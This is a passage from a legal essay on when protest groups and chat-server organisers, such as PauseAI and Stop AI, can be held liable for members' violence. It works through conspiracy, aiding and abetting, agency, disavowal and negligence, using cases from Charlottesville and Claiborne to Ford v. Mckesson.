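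The organisers had planned the rally on Discord. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, said in *Sines v Hill* (2024) that their servers were full of messages in which they hoped for violence and planned to provoke it. Members had discussed whether someone could drive a car through demonstrators blocking a street. The main organiser, Jason Kessler, encouraged people to bring signposts and shields that could be used as weapons, and wanted followers to tip off anti-fascists about the location so that they would come and fight. Defendants told the court that they had acted in self-defence, and some said that they had never met Fields. But conspirators need not all know one another, and the jury found every defendant at the trial liable for conspiracy under Virginia law. It could not agree on the federal conspiracy claims.

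The jury awarded more than $26 million, about $2 million in compensation and $24 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made the conspirators jointly liable for about $1.3 million of the compensation, so the victims could collect all of it from any one of them. Fields alone owed the remaining $700,000, which was for emotional distress, because the judge had not included inflicting it among the aims of the conspiracy. Four defendants appealed, arguing that nobody had sued them over the assaults themselves. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in July 2024, holding in effect that people who conspire to commit assaults can owe compensation for the harm the assaults cause.

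The trial judge had also cut the punitive damages to $350,000 under a Virginia statutory cap. The Fourth Circuit decided that the cap applied separately to each victim, which brought the total to $2.8 million, according to Cooley's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Charlottesville Conspiracy Verdict, Reinstates $2.8 Million in Punitive Damages* (2024), a press release from one of the victims' law firms.

In 2018, long before the trial, the judge dismissed Michael Peinovich from the case. Peinovich, a podcaster, had promoted the rally and was due to speak at it, but the judge found that the complaint did not adequately allege that he had joined a plan for violence. This involvement was not enough, even though it was much greater than that of an ordinary reader of a Discord server. The victims did not sue Discord.

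### The Prairieland prosecution

The Charlottesville messages left the jury little doubt about what the organisers wanted. A more recent case from Texas is harder. On the night of 4 July 2025, a group dressed in black gathered outside the Prairieland Detention Center, where the government holds immigrants awaiting deportation. They let off fireworks, and some of the group damaged vehicles and a camera. When police officer Thomas Gross arrived, Benjamin Song, a former Marine reservist, shot him. Gross survived.

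Prosecutors called the group an "antifa cell", after the loose anti-fascist movement that President Trump had ordered officials to treat as a domestic terrorist organisation. *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas, 2026) describes encrypted chats, some limited to trusted participants, in which members scouted the site and discussed bringing guns, medical kits and fireworks. A woman who had pleaded guilty testified that Song proposed freeing the detainees at a "gear check" the night before. He told the group to bring rifles because, he said, he was not going to be arrested.

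The defendants said they had planned a peaceful, noisy show of support for the people inside. Their lawyers said those who brought guns, which is legal in Texas, did so for protection, and that most of the group had begun to leave before the shooting. Song's lawyer argued that the officer had drawn his own gun, and that Song had fired at the ground and the bullet had bounced.

Prosecutors charged Song and four others with attempted murder, although only Song had fired. They argued that the group's planning made a shooting foreseeable (Stengle, 2026, *8 accused of antifa ties convicted on terrorism charges*, Associated Press), which is the reasoning of the Pinkerton rule. The jury did not accept this argument and acquitted the four others of attempted murder in March 2026, but it convicted Song of trying to kill Gross.

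The jury convicted all eight people charged over the protest itself of riot, two explosives offences for the fireworks, and providing material support to terrorists. *The DOJ says it won its first terrorism trial against antifa* (Osibamowo, 2026) explains that material support covers many kinds of help to people who commit certain listed federal crimes. The crimes here were attempted murder of a federal officer and destruction of government property. Prosecutors did not have to show that anybody belonged to antifa, or that it existed. Judge Mark Pittman asked them, "Whether it's antifa or the Methodist Women's Auxiliary of Weatherford, why does it matter?" Very little could count as help. According to The Intercept (2026), prosecutors told jurors that the black clothing had assisted the shooting by making the group's members hard to tell apart.

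Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody knows why they treated the charges differently. They may have thought the others expected vandalism but not a shooting. That would be a reasonable distinction, but it made little difference to the punishment. Song received 100 years in prison. Of the four people acquitted of attempted murder, one received 70 years and three received 50, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026). Three people whom prosecutors had never charged with that crime also received 50. Those who pleaded guilty received much shorter terms, from 22 months to 15 years, according to the Texas prosecutors' *Remainder of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced* (2026), which lists one person as still awaiting sentence.

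Four defendants had filed notices of appeal by the end of June (KERA News, *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions*, 2026). Song may seek a new trial over the ricochet argument, which Federman and Van Horn say his lawyers could not develop properly (*What the Prairieland Jury Never Got to Hear*, 2026). Many of the defendants also faced state charges. Some of the convictions may be overturned, and a case with such heavy political backing is a poor guide to what an ordinary prosecutor would do.

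Two details are still relevant to organisers of open groups. Three of the people convicted had been involved in the Emma Goldman Book Club, which shared anarchist and socialist pamphlets. Prosecutors called the club a front and used the pamphlets as evidence of shared beliefs, so lawful reading matter reached the jury in much the same way as Harper's speeches had. Daniel Sanchez Estrada was not at the protest, but after the arrests he moved a box of political literature from his home to another address at his wife's request. He received 30 years for concealing evidence. An administrator who hurriedly deletes a server's logs after a member attacks somebody could face a similar charge, even if the logs are harmless.

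### Helping, and merely hosting

A person can be guilty of aiding and abetting without joining an agreement. Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving someone substantial help in committing a wrong. Federal law punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as if that person had committed it. The helper must want the crime to succeed, so a locksmith who opens a door for a burglar he believes is the owner is not guilty of aiding the burglary.

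In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a man had taken part in a drug deal at which somebody fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that he could be guilty of aiding the armed version of the crime only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away. In the example of the blocked door, the others aided the armed assault only if they knew about Carl's knife while they could still leave, and wanted the assault itself or chose to go along with it. Under the Pinkerton rule, it may be enough that they should have expected the armed assault. A prosecutor who can't prove that they knew will therefore prefer to charge conspiracy.

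The leading case on liability for hosting wrongdoers is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms, done too little to remove it, and recommended its videos to users.

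The Court accepted the family's allegations for the sake of argument and still ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated the Islamic State like a billion other users, in a relationship that was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". They had not given the gunman any special help, and the family could not point to any link between the platforms and this massacre. Recommending the videos did not change this, because the software matched any content with any user who seemed likely to watch it. The Court also reasoned that failing to remove someone is usually an omission, which counts as help only if there was a duty to act.

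The Court said that a provider might still be liable if it offered its service in an unusual way, or if its help was so systematic that it amounted to taking part in every crime the group committed. The less connected the help is to the particular attack, the more help a claimant must prove.

The Court ruled similarly in two later cases. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it unanimously threw out Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Justice Kagan wrote that a company does not aid a crime merely because it knows that some customers misuse its products, even if it could take steps to reduce the misuse. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Court held that an internet provider is not liable for copyright infringement merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. Both rulings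 concern large companies with millions of customers, and they involve different statutes.

Moderators of a small, volunteer-run Discord server may know members by name, so they can't always claim to be as passive and indifferent as the platforms in *Taamneh*. Even so, a moderator who reads a member's plan to attack an office and does nothing has not helped him under *Taamneh* unless she had a duty to act, and a separate federal law shields hosts from most civil claims over what users post. If she instead moves him to a hidden channel so that he can keep planning undisturbed, she is giving him help that other members don't get.

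### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

When Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace over the 2016 and 2017 protests in North Dakota, the issue, at least by the company's account, was the difference between giving a movement a place to talk and giving it trainers and equipment.

Energy Transfer built the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which passes near the reservation of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. Thousands of people camped nearby to oppose it, and some trespassed, damaged equipment and fought with police. The company sued Greenpeace, accusing it of training and supplying protesters, paying people to go there and spreading falsehoods about the pipeline. A federal judge dismissed an earlier version of the suit, which alleged racketeering, in 2019, and the company then sued in state court.

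In March 2025 a jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay about $667 million. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that the jury found them at fault for inciting illegal acts against the pipeline company and for publishing false statements that damaged its reputation. The jury held Greenpeace USA liable on every claim, including trespass and conspiracy, and the other two organisations on some. Judge James Gion later cut the total to $345 million and entered judgment for that amount in February 2026.

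Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing that the judge had let in irrelevant evidence and given the jury faulty instructions. It also argued that jurors in Morton County, where many people remember the protests with anger and depend on the energy industry, were biased. Gion refused on 2 November 2026. He noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial and that a second long trial in Fargo could delay other cases for years. He left the alleged legal errors to the appeal, which Greenpeace says it will take to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

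Energy Transfer says that a jury unanimously found Greenpeace responsible for harm it caused. Greenpeace (2026) calls the suit a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation" meant to silence critics by exhausting them, and says it denies Indigenous people credit for leading their own protest. *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace's rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a committee of lawyers and scholars who watched the whole trial called it fundamentally unfair. The committee calls itself independent, but one of its members, Steven Donziger, is best known for a long legal fight against Chevron, so Energy Transfer is unlikely to be persuaded.

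If the jury was right about the facts, the trespass parts of the verdict are fairly ordinary, because an organisation that trains people to trespass and gives them the equipment has done much more than host them. If Greenpeace is right, a court has held it liable for the acts of a crowd that other people led, and any organisation that sends a few staff to a large protest should worry. Appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's view of the facts, so Greenpeace probably has a better chance of winning on the legal errors that Gion declined to address. Part of the award is for defamation, which has nothing to do with responsibility for protesters.

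The most instructive defendant for PauseAI is Greenpeace International, which is also a Dutch foundation and was still tried in an American court. It has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands over the American case, but in August Gion ordered it to withdraw any claim there that the North Dakota suit had no legal basis. He also barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict.

### A discussion server and a planning channel

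The choice of platform reveals very little, since the Charlottesville organisers used the same software as PauseAI. Private channels are not decisive either. PauseAI's teams have them, and people planning a lawful march have good reason not to discuss it in front of strangers. The use of encrypted messages can carry some weight in court, as it did against the SHAC and Prairieland defendants, but many people use them, including the government's own expert witness in the Prairieland trial.

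A conversation becomes a plan when people settle on an unlawful act and start dividing up the work. They name a place and a date, someone offers to drive, someone else asks how many guards there are and gets an answer, and they begin to choose who can see the messages. People on an open server may argue for months over whether sabotage is ever justified without agreeing to do anything. Hosting that argument is still unpleasant, and there may be good reasons to stop it.

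If four members of a server with several thousand members plan an arson in a side channel, only those four are conspirators, even if others came across the channel and read it. The organisation is not part of the conspiracy unless people acting for it joined in. Courts will look especially closely at how the organisers replied. "Take this off the server" can be read as a rebuke or as advice to continue somewhere safer, so a moderator who intends a rebuke should say plainly that the group will have no part in the plan.

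Groups that practise civil disobedience are more exposed to conspiracy liability. Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and people who plan that together are agreeing to break the law, however peacefully. That agreement meets the Pinkerton rule's first requirement, so their liability for a member's violence would depend on whether the violence was foreseeable. They can lower that risk by ruling out weapons and physical contact in writing, telling everyone who takes part, and calling the action off if somebody turns up armed or starts talking about hurting people. An unenforced rule would not help much, since a jury would also see the messages in which members ignored it.

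Prosecutors have not so far alleged that anyone on PauseAI's server or Stop AI's forum, both of which Daniel Moreno-Gama joined, agreed to the attack of April 2026 or helped him with it. Even if the police find the young woman who telephoned his hotel, her call would make her an accomplice only if she knew what he intended to do and was trying to help him.

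## Acts done in the group's name

A group can also owe damages for an act that its leaders did not plan, encourage or help with, if the person who did it was acting for the group. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The usual example is a delivery driver who knocks somebody down on his round. His employer pays, even if it trained him well and had no reason to worry about him. It doesn't pay if he knocks somebody down while driving his own car on holiday, because he is then acting only for himself.

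An agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control, as an employed driver does for his employer. Few people in a campaign group are employees, but a volunteer can be an agent too. Joining a group does not make anyone its agent, and an agent may do things the group never authorised. The leading American case on both points arose from a civil rights boycott.

### The Port Gibson boycott

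In March 1966, black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, gave white officials a list of demands for desegregated schools, black police officers and jurors, and the use of "Mr." and "Mrs." instead of "boy" and "girl". The officials did not agree, and on 1 April several hundred people met at a church and voted unanimously to boycott the town's white merchants, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982). The boycott's main organiser was Charles Evers, the only paid representative in Mississippi of the NAACP, the national civil rights organisation.

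Supporters stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of black customers. Organisers read the names out at meetings and printed them in a newsletter. Some supporters went further, and the trial judge listed ten incidents. In the four most clearly connected with the boycott, people fired at two houses, threw a brick through a windscreen and destroyed a woman's flowers. None of the victims stopped using the white shops. One of them, James Gilmore, grabbed a shotgun, chased the car from which he thought the shots had come and caught three young men. The judge did not find that any violence happened after 1966.

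Evers had used violent language. The sheriff, who was at the 1966 meeting, reported that Evers said black people who broke the boycott would "have their necks broken" by their own people. In April 1969 a police officer shot and killed a young black man, Roosevelt Jackson, and the boycott tightened again. Evers told a crowd that the sheriff could not sleep with boycott-breakers at night. Two days later he said of anyone caught in a "racist" store, "we're gonna break your damn neck". But in the first of these 1969 speeches he had said that it would be wrong to shoot white people or bomb their homes.

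Seventeen merchants sued the NAACP, another organisation and 146 individuals. After an eight-month trial, the judge found 130 defendants jointly liable for everything the merchants had lost over seven years. The total was $1,250,699, including penalties and legal fees. He held the national NAACP liable because it had known what Evers was doing and "never repudiated those acts". Mississippi's highest court released 38 defendants but upheld the judgment against the rest, reasoning that any force or threats made the whole boycott illegal.

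The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in 1982 without a dissent. Justice Stevens wrote that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott, so the merchants could recover only the losses that violence had caused. People who had committed violence were liable for it, but merely belonging to the same group did not make someone liable unless the group itself had unlawful aims and that person specifically intended to further them.

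The Court then considered how Evers might be liable for what other people did. It named three possibilities:

1. He *authorised, directed or ratified* a specific unlawful act. To ratify an act is to adopt it as one's own afterwards.
2. His speeches were *likely to incite* lawless action, and such action followed within a reasonable period.
3. He gave *other, specific instructions* to commit violence, and the speeches helped to prove it.

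Apart from the speeches themselves, the merchants had no evidence that Evers had authorised, ratified or ordered violence. The incitement claim failed largely because violence did not promptly follow the speeches. With one possible exception, the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after that year's speech, and the judge had found none after the speeches of 1969. The justices conceded that listeners might have understood Evers as inviting violence, and said that if violence had followed, it would have raised "a substantial question" about his liability. Judges have since disagreed about whether the decision also rules out claims that a protest leader was merely negligent.

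The national NAACP's liability depended entirely on Evers's, so the judgment against it failed too. Stevens added that it would have failed even if Evers had been liable. Evers was the NAACP's agent, but the trial judge had not found that he was authorized to threaten or commit violence, and a member of the national board testified that such statements contradicted its policy. The trial judge had also found that the NAACP provided lawyers and bail for people arrested during the boycott. The Court replied that the NAACP regularly did this for poor black defendants nationwide, so the help did not prove that it knew of the violence and approved. A group that gave such help only to members accused of violence, and celebrated them, would have a much weaker defense.

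### The engineers' letterhead

Six weeks earlier, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the same justices of the U.S. Supreme Court had held a nonprofit association liable for the acts of two of its volunteers. The Society had over 90,000 members and published safety codes, written largely by volunteers from industry. Forty-six states had adopted its boiler code.

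In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped to draft a letter asking the Society whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, complied with the code. The Society passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. A full-time employee of the Society signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the Society's stationery. It suggested that such devices might be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. Hydrolevel sued, and by the time of the trial it had sold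 all its assets except the lawsuit.

The Society argued that it should not be liable unless it had ratified the two men's acts or they had meant to benefit it. The Court held it liable because Hardin had apparent authority. A person has apparent authority if an organisation has led outsiders to reasonably believe that he may act for it. His own claim to speak for the organisation isn't enough. Justice Blackmun reasoned that the letter was damaging only because of the Society's reputation. If the Society were liable only for acts it had ratified, it could protect itself by taking care not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

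Justice Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the decision left voluntary associations unable to protect themselves, because members control an association much more loosely than shareholders and directors control a business. He said the Society would now be liable even if an employee stole its stationery and gave it to McDonnell & Miller. That seems exaggerated, since the Society had given Hardin the job of answering such letters but had done nothing to suggest that a thief could speak for it. The majority also noted that the Society had found a way to protect itself after the lawsuit by publishing its answers so that other engineers could spot mistakes. But Powell was right to worry about the cost, since the trial court had awarded more than $7 million and the case eventually settled for $4.75 million.

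*Hydrolevel* was a competition case, but the justices relied on general principles of agency, and they cited it in *Claiborne* when they said that the NAACP is responsible for its agents' acts. For campaign groups, it matters mainly when the harm is done with words. A letter condemning a boiler part does harm only if readers trust the letterhead, whereas a firebomb does the same damage whoever throws it. Apparent authority is therefore unlikely to make a group liable for an arson attack, but it could make the group liable if a regional organiser used its official account to spread a false accusation about a company or to threaten one of the company's staff.

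On a chat server, official accounts and the labels that mark moderators or team leaders serve the same purpose as letterhead. A user who posts occasionally, as Daniel Moreno-Gama did on PauseAI's server, has neither, but a former organiser who still has the password to the group's account may have both.

### The rule for trade unions

Trade unions have long had the same problem, because strikes sometimes turn violent and a national union may have little control over its local branches. The U.S. Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 gave them special protection. In a labour dispute, a federal court may not hold a union, its officers or its members liable for the unlawful acts of individuals "except upon clear proof" that the defendant took part in or authorised the acts, or ratified them after learning of them.

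The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mine Workers v. Gibbs* (1966) explains how much proof that is. Armed members of a local branch of the United Mine Workers had stopped Paul Gibbs from opening a coal mine with workers from a rival union, and had beaten one of that union's organisers. The national union sent a man to take charge, with orders to stop the violence and keep the picket small. He succeeded, but the picketing went on for nine months. Gibbs lost his job as the mine's superintendent and sued the national union. An appeals court ruled for him, comparing the pickets to a man who knocks you down your front steps and then stands guard at the door.

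The Supreme Court disagreed. It said clear proof is more than the ordinary civil standard but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the appeals court had only an "impression" that the union had endorsed violence. There was no "rigid requirement" that a union disavow past violence. Gibbs had to prove either that the union approved of the violence, or that it took part in or knowingly tolerated later acts that were unlawful in themselves or deliberately relied on the earlier violence for their force. The justices wanted national unions to step in and calm things down, and thought unions would hesitate if stepping in made them liable for harm already done.

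A later case shows that unions have considerable protection even without the clear-proof rule. Between 1969 and 1973, three local branches of the same union held 48 wildcat strikes, or strikes without the national union's permission, at one company's mines in West Virginia. Each time, the district office sent someone to tell the miners to return to work, but it disciplined no one, for fear of making things worse. *Limiting Parent Union Liability for Local Union Wildcat Strikes*, a law journal's comment on the case, quotes a miner who said that "nobody tells me when to work and when not to work".

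In *Carbon Fuel Co. v. United Mine Workers of America* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a jury instruction that made the national union liable if it had not used all reasonable means to prevent or end strikes by its branches. The statute governing claims for breach of a labour contract applied the ordinary law of agency. The union won under that law because its constitution forbade branches to strike without permission and nobody above them had started, supported or ratified the strikes. The company also argued that the union had promised to control its miners, but the two sides had removed such a promise from their contract. A campaign group that promises a city in a written agreement to control its marchers might therefore take on a duty that it would not otherwise have.

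### Is a chat server like a union?

If a union, with its membership roll, elected officers, constitution and disciplinary powers, is not automatically answerable for its branches, it would be odd to hold a server's administrators answerable for strangers they know only by username. The 1932 law arose from a fear that lawsuits over acts beyond unions' practical control could destroy them. That fear applies at least as strongly to a volunteer group with a few thousand euros in the bank.

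The comparison with a union is less favourable to a server in other ways. Congress wrote the clear-proof rule for labour disputes, so PauseAI could not rely on it, although the First Amendment gave the NAACP some similar protection. A union's constitution and minutes also make it fairly easy to find out who could authorise what, whereas an informal group may have to argue about it from old chat messages. A moderator can also remove a troublesome member in seconds, which no union official can do to a miner. However, removal controls only what he posts on the server, not what he does offline, such as making a petrol bomb.

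The comparison with unions works best for local groups. A PauseAI chapter that plans its own protests resembles a union branch, and the global foundation resembles the national union. The foundation could reduce its risk by stating in writing what chapters may do in its name, as the miners' constitution did. An ordinary account holder is more like a bystander at the picket line.

### What disavowal achieves in law

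The Mississippi judge had treated the NAACP's silence about Evers as approval. The U.S. Supreme Court said that nobody has a legal duty to repudiate another person's acts unless they could otherwise be liable for them. Failing to condemn a stranger's crime therefore creates no liability.

A group's silence about an act can count against it if the person was acting for the group. In *Hydrolevel*, Chief Justice Burger agreed that the Society should pay but disliked the majority's broad rule. He relied instead on the jury's finding that the Society had "ratified or adopted" its volunteers' acts, and pointed out that it had never disavowed them. A group is in a similar position if it learns that its press officer has sent a threat in its name and does not disavow the threat for a month.

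To ratify an act, a group must know what happened and accept it as its own. Traditionally, the person who acted must also have claimed to be acting for the group. A campaign leader who says she is glad that an unconnected man attacked an executive has therefore not ratified the attack. Her remark would very probably be lawful in the United States, but prosecutors who had other reasons to think she was involved could use it as evidence, as they did with Joshua Harper's speeches in the animal rights case.

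Disavowal is most useful for ending apparent authority. After Stop AI announced that its co-founder, Sam Kirchner, was no longer a member, nobody who read the announcement could reasonably think he spoke for the group. But disavowing someone does not free a group from liability for what that person had authority to do at the time. An insincere disavowal also gives little protection, as the leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon discovered.

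Nothing published so far suggests that Moreno-Gama claimed to act for PauseAI or Stop AI, so neither group had anything to ratify. Condemning the attack probably did not affect either group's liability.

### What disavowal achieves morally

Whether a group condemns an attack or stays silent afterwards does not change whether it is to blame. A disavowal is useful mainly because of what people learn from it. Someone thinking of copying the attack learns that the campaigners he admires would be appalled. The people he might target learn that the group does not want them hurt, and members learn what the group expects of them.

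PauseAI condemned the April attack "unequivocally", wished Altman and his family safety, and said that it had banned the suspect from its server. It also admitted that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when others realised that investigators might need them. An account that includes such awkward details is easier to believe than one that only condemns the attack.

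Goldman reports that both PauseAI and Stop AI also said the suspect had never been a member. Denying his membership does not condemn what he did. If the groups had said nothing else, a potential imitator would have learned only that they did not want to be associated with him.

Some leaders condemn an attack but agree with the attacker's beliefs. Sam Altman came close to this after an attack on his own home. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, he called fear of AI justified while rejecting violence, and he clearly did not approve of the attack. A campaigner can likewise say that the danger is real and the attack was wrong. Praising the attacker's courage or sincerity is different, because it offers the next attacker some of the admiration he may be looking for. "He went too far, but at least he did something" is hardly a condemnation,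 since it implies that people who obey the law are doing nothing.

PauseAI used the occasion to defend its cause, though it did not praise the suspect. It argued that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. That may well be true in general, but it is an uncomfortable argument in this case because the suspect had been on PauseAI's server for about two years.

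A leader who stays silent is harder to judge, because she may be waiting for the facts or following a lawyer's advice. Her silence is wrong if people will reasonably take it for consent, for example when the attacker claimed to act for the group or members are cheering him in its chat. PauseAI had good reason to speak, since some commentators were already calling the suspect a "PauseAI activist" and he had posted on its server as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

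A leader who condemns an attack only when a reporter asks may be sincere. Small groups often have no press officer, and a leader with no connection to the attack may not think anyone wants her opinion. What she has told her own members is better evidence of what she thinks, because she has less to gain from pretending to them. If she condemned the violence to reporters but joked about it in the group's chat, the joke is the better guide to her views. Condemning an attack to members is also more likely to prevent another one.

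The last case is a group that critics expect to condemn every stranger who shares its aims. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published on the day of the attack, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and had no reported connection with the suspect. Its statement was decent and probably useful, but it would be unreasonable to demand one after every attack. Large movements would have to issue them constantly, and silence about any attack would start to look like approval. When somebody shot at an Indianapolis councillor's house over a data centre that same month, hardly anyone would have expected every residents' group that opposes a data centre to issue a statement.

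### Does the demand presuppose guilt?

PauseAI objected to commentators who used the attack to make the whole movement look extremist. The same objection applies to demands for disavowal. We don't ask dentists to condemn a murder committed by another dentist, because it would not occur to us that they approved. Asking a campaigner to condemn a firebombing seems to treat her as a suspect because of her opinions, and if she answers, she may seem to accept that the suspicion was fair. Many Muslims have made this complaint about demands that they condemn terrorist attacks.

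One can reply that people may ask for a statement without suspecting anyone. A bank has done nothing wrong when criminals send emails with its logo, but customers still expect it to warn them because they will believe the bank. Similarly, someone who distrusts Altman and the police might listen to PauseAI.

This is a good reason to ask for a condemnation from groups that potential imitators respect, or whose name or server has come up in the case, but not from everybody who thinks AI is dangerous. A condemnation does not prove innocence, since a guilty group would condemn the attack too. It is also no reason to keep asking once a group has answered. PauseAI and Stop AI had both condemned the attack within five days, and a critic who kept demanding that they do so would be making an accusation.

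## Negligence and foreseeable violence

A campaigner who did not urge, plan, help with or approve an attack may still have to pay damages for negligence if his carelessness caused it. Negligence can worry protest groups more than the other grounds of liability because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted, knew about or even thought of the violence. In November 2026 DeRay Mckesson, a prominent Black Lives Matter activist, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the Constitution allows such claims against protest leaders.

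### What negligence requires

Courts divide the requirements for negligence slightly differently. In Louisiana, where Mckesson's case arose, the injured person must prove the five elements that Judge Edith Jones (2026) lists in *Ford v. McKesson*. For example, a spectator might bring a negligence claim if the organisers of a rally put up a stage without tightening the bolts and it collapses on them.

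1. *Injury.* The stage broke the spectator's leg.
2. *Duty.* The organisers owed her a duty of care, since they had invited her to stand beside it.
3. *Breach.* They did not take reasonable care, because a careful person would have checked the bolts.
4. *Cause.* Her leg would probably not have broken if they had checked.
5. *Scope.* A broken leg is the kind of harm that the duty exists to prevent. If a thief had taken her handbag in the confusion, the organisers' carelessness would have helped him, but nobody tightens bolts to prevent theft.

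### Reasonable care in numbers

In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, suggested a test for reasonable care. His case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Hand said people should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L.

Suppose someone organises a march of 2,000 people. A thrown bottle might seriously injure somebody, which would cost $400,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. Ten trained stewards, who can calm people down and fetch the police, cost $2,500. The table gives invented chances of a serious injury on two routes.

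| Route | Stewards | Chance of injury | Expected loss | Saved by the last ten stewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0 | 2% | $8,000 | |
| Pavement | 10 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Pavement | 20 | 0.4% | $1,600 | $400 |
| Highway | 0 | 10% | $40,000 | |
| Highway | 10 | 6% | $24,000 | $16,000 |
| Highway | 20 | 4% | $16,000 | $8,000 |

On the pavement, a careful organiser would pay for ten stewards but not for twenty, because the second ten would cost $2,500 and reduce the expected harm by only $400. On the highway, she would need at least twenty. Strictly, she should compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, because stewards never remove all of it.

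She could also avoid most of the risk by staying off the highway. That costs no money, but fewer people will notice the march, and that loss is hard to measure in money. A court would probably give little weight to what she gains from an illegal route. Calling off a lawful march is a much greater loss, and the First Amendment exists partly to stop courts from ignoring it.

In a real case nobody knows these figures. Jurors usually hear only that people must act as a reasonably careful person would. They also decide after the injury, when it is easy to believe that anyone could have seen it coming.

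### Other people's crimes

American courts do not usually require people to control what other adults do. A man who overhears a stranger planning an assault can walk on without becoming liable for it. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship with either the person who may do harm or the person who may suffer it. Parents have to restrain a young child they know to be dangerous, and in many states a therapist has to act if a patient threatens to kill someone. Schools and hotels have to take reasonable steps to protect their pupils and guests.

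Athletes sexually abused by a taekwondo coach sued two organisations in a case that reached California's highest court in 2021. The courts let the claim proceed against USA Taekwondo, which registered the coach and could bar him. They held that the US Olympic Committee, which had power over USA Taekwondo but no direct dealings with the coach, owed the athletes no duty.

Someone who runs an open chat server can ban users but has not vouched for them, so a court would be unlikely to find that PauseAI had a special relationship with Daniel Moreno-Gama. A group has a closer relationship with an organiser it has appointed to deal with the public.

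People are usually not liable for merely failing to stop a crime, but they can be liable if their own carelessness brings one about. For example, someone who lends his car to a visibly drunk man has done more than fail to stop him from driving. The Louisiana Supreme Court relied on this distinction in Mckesson's case in 2022, when it rejected any general duty to protect others from criminals but recognised "a duty not to negligently precipitate the crime of a third party". Judges have disagreed ever since about whether Mckesson did anything that could count as precipitating a crime.

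### A thrown rock in Baton Rouge

On 5 July 2016 police officers in Baton Rouge shot and killed Alton Sterling, a black man. Hundreds of people protested four days later. The protest began peacefully, but some people later looted a petrol station's shop and threw water bottles at the police, and part of the crowd moved into the road. While Officer John Ford was making an arrest, somebody threw a rock or a piece of concrete into his face. The blow knocked out teeth, injured his jaw and gave him a concussion. He spent 18 hours in a dentist's chair, his vision is still clouded, and he left the police to work in construction. Nobody has identified the thrower.

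Ford sued Mckesson, who had travelled to Baton Rouge the day before the protest. Ford alleged that Mckesson had organised the protest and led it onto a public highway, and should have foreseen that the police would come to clear the road and that violence would follow. He did not claim that Mckesson threw the rock or told anyone else to throw it.

Ten years later, the case against Mckesson has still not gone to trial. A district judge dismissed it in 2017, relying on *Claiborne*, the Mississippi boycott case. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, revived the negligence claim in 2019. The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2020 because it was unclear whether Louisiana law allowed the claim. The Louisiana Supreme Court said it did, and the Fifth Circuit revived the claim again in 2023. Eleven days later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided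 *Counterman*, which ruled out negligence as the standard for punishing threats. The Court declined to hear Mckesson's appeal in April 2024, but Justice Sotomayor wrote that she expected the lower courts to take *Counterman* into account.

Until then, judges had assumed that Ford's allegations were true, as they must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the start. After the two sides had gathered evidence, Mckesson asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge granted it in July 2024. According to the Middle District of Louisiana's *Ford v. Mckesson*, Ford had evidence for hardly any of his allegations:

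- Mckesson had retweeted one announcement of the protest, and said he had met its organisers only that night.
- Ford first testified that he had not heard Mckesson give orders, and then that he had heard him tell people to come out into the road.
- A video filmed partly by Mckesson showed him walking in the middle of the crowd, not at its head.

Ford's lawyers also argued that Mckesson had probably thrown a water bottle at the police, because officers had seen him pick one up. Ford himself had not seen him throw it.

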